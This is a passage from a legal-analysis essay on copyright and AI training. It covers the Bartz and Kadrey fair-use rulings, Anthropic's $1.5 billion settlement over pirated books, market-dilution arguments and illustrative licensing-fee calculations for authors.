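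He wrote the post in response to a public outcry. The news site 404 Media had reported that booksellers were receiving bulk orders from unknown buyers, whom they suspected of supplying AI companies, and social media users concluded that those companies were destroying rare books. Guadamuz saw no evidence that the buyers were connected to AI companies, or that AI companies were destroying unique books, and promised to join the protesters if any appeared. Some appeared within three weeks. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, describes how 404 Media had a seller hide a tracking device in an order of around 1,000 books and followed the shipment to an Amazon AI training facility. This connects one shipment to an AI company, but it does not show that the books were the last of their kind, which Guadamuz had also wanted evidence of.

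### Shadow libraries and the source of the data

Guadamuz is less favourable to the companies on pirated books. In his other July 2025 post on TechnoLlama, he says there is a serious argument that "the source of the data really does matter", and that using shadow libraries has made fair use harder to sustain. He also sees the United States and the EU moving towards a shared position that would allow some training, under fair use in the US and subject to owners' right to opt out in the EU, but would not accept torrents or material that the owner has not made available. As evidence from the EU, he cites its code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories promise not to circumvent technical protection measures.

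The code is weak evidence because it is voluntary and, as Guadamuz notes, Meta said it would not sign. He could have made a stronger case from the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which allows text and data mining only for works the miner can lawfully access. In the US, his claim fits Alsup's ruling well but fits the other ruling of that summer much less well.

Meta had also taken books from shadow libraries, and internal emails suggest that it did so knowingly. One of these libraries, LibGen, was a source for Anthropic too, according to Fortune's *Anthropic reaches $1.5 billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (2025). The authors in Kadrey argued that downloading from shadow libraries should by itself defeat fair use, but Judge Chhabria disagreed. He reasoned that calling the download piracy assumed the answer, since the fair use test is meant to determine whether the copying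 was unlawful. He considered the download together with the training it was for, and found the download transformative because the training was.

Chhabria thought the source of the training data could matter. Using pirated copies might show bad faith, although he was unsure how much bad faith still counts in fair use cases. It would also matter if Meta's downloads had helped the shadow libraries' operators continue copying, but the authors had produced no evidence of that. Mass Law Blog highlights his broader view that training without permission will usually be illegal because of market dilution.

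The two judges disagree about what counts as a separate use. Alsup's approach seems better suited to Anthropic's facts, since a permanent library of books that the company might never train on needs its own justification. Chhabria is more persuasive about the word "piracy", but he does less to explain why a good purpose for reading a book should excuse a company from paying for it. A student with an excellent reason to consult a textbook still has to buy or borrow one. For now, the source of the data is a condition in the EU, while in the United States it matters more to some judges than to others. Guadamuz's prediction of convergence may come true, but in July 2025 only one American ruling clearly supported it.

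The remaining claim against Meta concerns uploading. BitTorrent splits a file into pieces, and a computer downloading the file normally sends the pieces it already has to other users. Seeding means staying connected afterwards to supply the complete file. If Meta's computers did either with the authors' books, Meta was distributing them, which is a separate exclusive right. The training defence is harder to use here, because sending pieces of a novel to other users does nothing to train Llama. Meta's best answer is probably that some uploading was an unavoidable side effect of a lawful download. That argument would work better for pieces sent during the download than for seeding afterwards, so the claim may depend largely on how Meta's engineers configured the software.

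### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over its pirated library. The trial was due in December 2025, according to Maginative's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement Is a Pyrrhic Victory for Authors*, and two features of US procedure made it extremely dangerous for the company.

One was statutory damages, which copyright owners can claim without proving actual loss. The statute normally allows a court to award between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The other was class certification, a judge's permission for a few plaintiffs to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In July 2025 Alsup let the three authors represent the owners of registered books in two of the pirate collections. Ten books at the highest rate would have cost Anthropic $1.5 million. The table applies the same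 rates to the 482,000 books that the settlement covered.

| Basis | Per book | Total for 482,000 books |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | About $3,000 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.3 billion |

The settlement is four times the minimum and 2 per cent of the maximum. A jury would have been unlikely to award the maximum, but Anthropic would have risked the company by going to trial. JURIST's *Anthropic agrees to $1.5B settlement in AI piracy lawsuit* reports that the agreement was described as the largest publicly reported copyright recovery in history. Maginative points out that it was still small compared with the $13 billion Anthropic had recently raised.

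Piracy claims also suit class actions much better than memorisation claims, because a list of downloaded files immediately shows which books a company took. The class still covered far fewer than seven million works, because many files were duplicates and US law generally allows statutory damages only for works registered in time. Anthropic agreed to pay another $3,000 for every work above 500,000, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic agrees to $1.5 billion settlement in largest copyright case*, but the final list stayed below that number. Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them, but it did not have to destroy Claude.

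The settlement set no legal precedent, because a settlement binds only the people it covers, although Justin Nelson, a lawyer for the authors, said it "sets a precedent requiring AI companies to pay copyright owners". Anthropic was also paying for how it had obtained the books, not for training on them. Its deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, told Fortune that the agreement resolved the authors' "remaining legacy claims" and stressed that Anthropic had won on training. Her account is closer to the legal position, but the company would not have paid $1.5 billion if it had thought those claims were weak.

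The settlement gives Anthropic no licence for future training and does not cover claims arising after 25 August 2025, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Anthropic to fork over US$1.5 billion in watershed settlement with authors*. Authors can still sue over infringing outputs. The settlement also ended the case before an appeal court could choose between Alsup's and Chhabria's treatment of pirated books, so another company that used the same shadow libraries cannot know which of the two a court will apply.

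Two months before the settlement, in the post on purchased books, Guadamuz wrote that damages for training would mostly be negligible in countries without statutory damages. The American figures support him. If Anthropic had owed only the price of each book, it would have paid less than $10 million for 482,000 books at $20 each.

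## Market harm and payment for training

Anthropic paid authors because it had pirated their books, not because it had trained on them. The fourth fair use factor covers whether training itself costs authors money, and authors have alleged three kinds of harm. Suppose a little-known writer's spy novel sells 2,000 copies a year. First, a chatbot might reproduce so much of the novel that some readers no longer need to buy it. Second, if the developer would have paid for permission to train on the novel had it not simply taken a copy, the writer has lost a licence fee. Third, people might use the chatbot to write hundreds of new spy novels, and readers might buy those instead. If sales of the original fall to 1,200 copies as a result, the writer has suffered market dilution, even if none of the new novels copies a sentence from it.

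### Why Meta won

Chhabria (2025), in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, considered all three harms and ruled for Meta on each, for very different reasons.

The thirteen authors could not show that Llama replaced their books. Neither side's expert got Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of the books, even with prompts designed to extract text. By comparison, Google won its book-scanning case even though users could see snippets totalling up to 16 per cent of a book.

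The plaintiffs relied mainly on lost licence fees. Chhabria held that these fees do not count as harm when the use is transformative, whether or not a market for training licences exists. Anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a possible fee, so if that counted as harm, the owner would always win this factor. Alsup had also refused to count lost training fees, according to Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*.

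Chhabria thought dilution could have won the case, but the authors had not mentioned it in their complaint or their own motion for summary judgment. He raised it himself, asking repeatedly at the hearing whether AI content could flood the market, according to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025). The authors' best evidence was a short passage in an expert report about AI-generated books on Amazon. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books shortly after Llama 3's release. Because fair use is a defence, Meta had to prove it, but once Meta had offered evidence of no harm, the authors needed some evidence in reply.

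The next plaintiff can use Chhabria's questions about the missing evidence as a guide. A spy novelist, for example, would have to show that the defendant's own model can write spy novels, since another company's model may have written the ones on Amazon. The novelist would also have to show that those books compete with the novelist's own book, and how many sales they have taken from it.

The hardest step is probably comparing the model with one trained without the copyrighted books. Chhabria expected such a model to write worse books and so do less damage. A developer could reply that a model trained on out-of-copyright books and a modest number of licensed ones would write spy novels nearly as well. If that is true, the unlicensed copying caused little of the dilution.

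### Schoolchildren and spy novels

Alsup had dismissed the dilution argument in Bartz. He compared training a model to "training schoolchildren to write well", which could also "result in an explosion of competing works", and thought the Copyright Act was not concerned with such competition. Chhabria called the analogy "inapt". A teacher who assigns a spy novel to thirty pupils might produce one rival novelist in twenty years, while one person with a language model could produce countless rival novels with very little time or creativity. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, welcomed Chhabria's rejection of the comparison.

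Alsup has a point about what copyright protects. Nobody owns the spy genre, and a writing school that trained a thousand spy novelists would owe existing spy novelists nothing, however many sales they lost. *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is subtitled "Competition Is Not Infringement".

But a writing school can teach from bought copies, whereas a developer has to make new ones. The court in Kadrey therefore had to decide whether to excuse the copying, not whether the rival novels infringe. Under the fourth factor, courts consider what would happen to the market if everybody copied in the same way, so the scale of the competition matters. I think Chhabria has the stronger argument, but only on the narrower question of whether to excuse the copying.

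Meta also argued that only infringing outputs could count as market harm. Chhabria replied that a reader who buys an AI-written romance instead of a human-written one has still substituted one book for the other. He accepted that this kind of harm had never decided an earlier case, because a single similar book has little effect on the original. But he said a language model can produce millions of them. He thought Agatha Christie's sales would probably survive, but the next Agatha Christie might never get noticed. News articles and gardening guides seemed to him more exposed than novels.

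### Who else accepts dilution?

The US Copyright Office had taken a similar view in a May 2025 report. It endorsed dilution as a harm under the fourth factor, citing the speed and scale of AI output, according to the law firm Troutman (2025). It went further than Chhabria on licence fees, which it thought could count where licensing was available or feasible. The Office concluded that some uses of works for training may be fair and others not, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes. Judges may find the report persuasive but do not have to follow it.

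Other courts do not have to follow Chhabria either. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025) describes his remarks on dilution as dicta, meaning comments the result did not depend on. Troutman adds that he supported the theory with a policy argument about new technology rather than precedent.

As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have decided a training case on dilution. The appeal ruling in Ross offers little guidance on dilution because Ross was building a direct rival to Westlaw. Before the ruling, Bloomberg Industry Group's *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026) reported that the theory did not really apply to Ross.

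Two pending cases could produce an answer. In one, music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. On 21 October the judge appeared open to Anthropic's fair use defence and said that "mash-up" lyrics written by AI might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about its outputs, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

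The other is the group of cases before Judge Stein in New York, where OpenAI (2026) argues that dilution is not a harm the law recognises. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, largely agrees, calling dilution a speculative, collective harm that fits poorly with individual rights. But he accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances. This could help the spy novelist, who might be able to show that particular AI novels took particular sales.

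Guadamuz published his post on payment about two weeks after the Bartz and Kadrey rulings. He mentions "two first decisions" in the United States and discusses Alsup's, but he does not name Kadrey or address dilution. *Why AI slop is taking over the world*, a post from about May 2026, describes how an AI-generated artist called IngaRose topped the iTunes charts. A plaintiff could cite that as evidence that people will pay for AI-generated work, although a chart position does not show whose sales fell.

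### Lost licence fees

Authors and publishers still seek licence fees. The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs suing OpenAI in New York, says the company could have paid a reasonable fee for the books it used. In a brief supporting the plaintiffs, Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that robust markets for training licences already exist and that damage to them counts as market harm.

Each side can cite an appeal ruling from New York. In 1994 the Second Circuit ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. The court counted the publishers' lost fees as market harm because a clearing house was already selling photocopying licences. In 2006 it refused to count lost fees for concert posters reproduced in a history of the Grateful Dead, because the book used them for a transformative purpose. A licensing market may therefore help the authors only if they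 first persuade Stein that training is not very transformative. In Ross, the trial judge found no transformative use and counted harm to a potential market for training data.

In March 2025 another judge declined to decide the market question before fair use. In the song lyrics case, she refused to find that Anthropic was causing irreparable harm to the publishers' licensing market. Brittain (2025), a Reuters reporter, quotes her objection that the publishers were asking her to define a market while fair use "remains unsettled".

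### Guadamuz's four obstacles

Guadamuz doubts that authors would earn much from licensing, whatever the courts decide. In his July 2025 TechnoLlama post, he describes the traditional model as "work → licensing → remuneration" and gives four reasons why it does not fit AI training.

The models already exist, and countries that do not enforce copyright can build more. This weakens authors' bargaining position over past training, but developers keep training new models and want new material for them. A model trained in 2025 contains no news from 2026, so newspapers can still sell their new reporting to developers.

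Guadamuz also objects that royalties normally come from a product that reaches the public, and a model does not publish the works it was trained on. He is right that this makes training unlike selling books or streaming songs. But Texaco's scientists did not publish their photocopies either, and the court still counted the lost licensing fees as market harm. If the law requires permission for copying, copyright owners can charge for it even when nobody outside the company sees the copies.

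The third obstacle is that a developer can buy one copy of a book and train on it. If Alsup is right, the spy novelist earns the royalty on a single sale, or nothing if the copy is second-hand. Under Chhabria's theory, buying a copy would sometimes not be enough, because dilution comes from what the model can write and does the same damage whether the developer bought the novel or pirated it.

Guadamuz also argues that each work is worth too little to justify the cost of a deal. He refers to models that need "billions of tokens". This understates his case, since Meta says it trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion. He asks readers to imagine Spotify's payment model "but a thousand times less money going to creators".

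### What is one novel worth?

A made-up example shows the force of the argument. Suppose the spy novel is 130,000 tokens long, the whole training set is 10 trillion tokens, and developers put $1 billion into a pool that they share out by token. The novel makes up 0.0000013 per cent of the data, so it earns:

$$\frac{130{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000} \times \$1{,}000{,}000{,}000 = \$13$$

Finding the novelist and agreeing a contract would cost more than that. Sag also argues that licensing at internet scale is impossible. Chhabria answers that developers could license many books at once, and he found it hard to believe that publishers would not acquire the rights to make such deals. Bulk deals would cut the paperwork but would not by themselves raise the price. A publisher with 10,000 such novels would receive $130,000, and each author's share would still be less than the price of a hardback.

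The weaker assumption is that every token is worth the same. Chhabria describes books as especially valuable training data, and one of Meta's own experts called them "long but consistent", a quality that helps a model handle long passages. Meta had been willing to pay for books but found licensing too difficult to arrange. Suppose the training set includes 500,000 novels of this length. They would make up only 0.65 per cent of the tokens, but if developers gave them a tenth of the pool because of their quality, that would come to $200 per novel.

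Actual offers have been higher still. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book, half of a $5,000 fee it would split with them, for a three-year licence to train an AI company's models.

| Basis | Payment per book |
|---|---|
| Illustration: equal payment per token | $13 |
| Illustration: a tenth of the pool for 500,000 books | $200 |
| HarperCollins offer, author's half | $2,500 |
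| HarperCollins offer, whole fee | $5,000 |

The HarperCollins offer shows that Guadamuz went too far when he called the value of a licensing market "negligible", but not every author could necessarily get the same terms. Paying $5,000 for every 130,000 tokens in the illustration would cost about $385 billion. A developer might pay that rate for a few thousand selected books and nothing for most of the web. Sag also argues that a licence bought for access to material, or to avoid a lawsuit, does not prove that a broader market exists.

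The price of a licence also depends on the law. If a developer can lawfully train on a second-hand copy it has bought, a licence is worth little more than the convenience of a clean file. If the developer needs permission, publishers can withhold a whole catalogue, and the developer has to consider how much worse its model would be without those works. Guadamuz's estimate fits the first situation better.

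The damage from dilution can exceed a book's value as training data. The spy novel might contribute $13 worth of training material, while the 800 lost sales in the earlier example would cost the writer $1,600 a year at a royalty of $2 a copy. A model trained on licensed books can still write spy novels, so even a well-run licensing scheme could leave the writer worse off.

### Grants, taxes and reform

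Guadamuz prefers grants for creators and taxes on large developers over copyright. He also suggests reforming the system, though he calls finding a solution "way above my pay grade". A law requiring the author's permission for training would mean that buying a single copy was no longer enough, but it would not solve the problem of scale.

Grants and taxes avoid the need to trace a work through a model or prove lost sales. Many European countries already compensate copyright owners for private copying in a similar way, through levies on blank media and copying devices. But it is hard to decide who should get the money. A $1 billion tax fund divided by token would pay the spy novelist the same $13, while the same fund divided equally among 100,000 writers would pay each $10,000. Equal division would help a struggling novelist much more, but it would be arts funding, and the amount would depend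 on what legislators chose to spend rather than on what a developer had copied.
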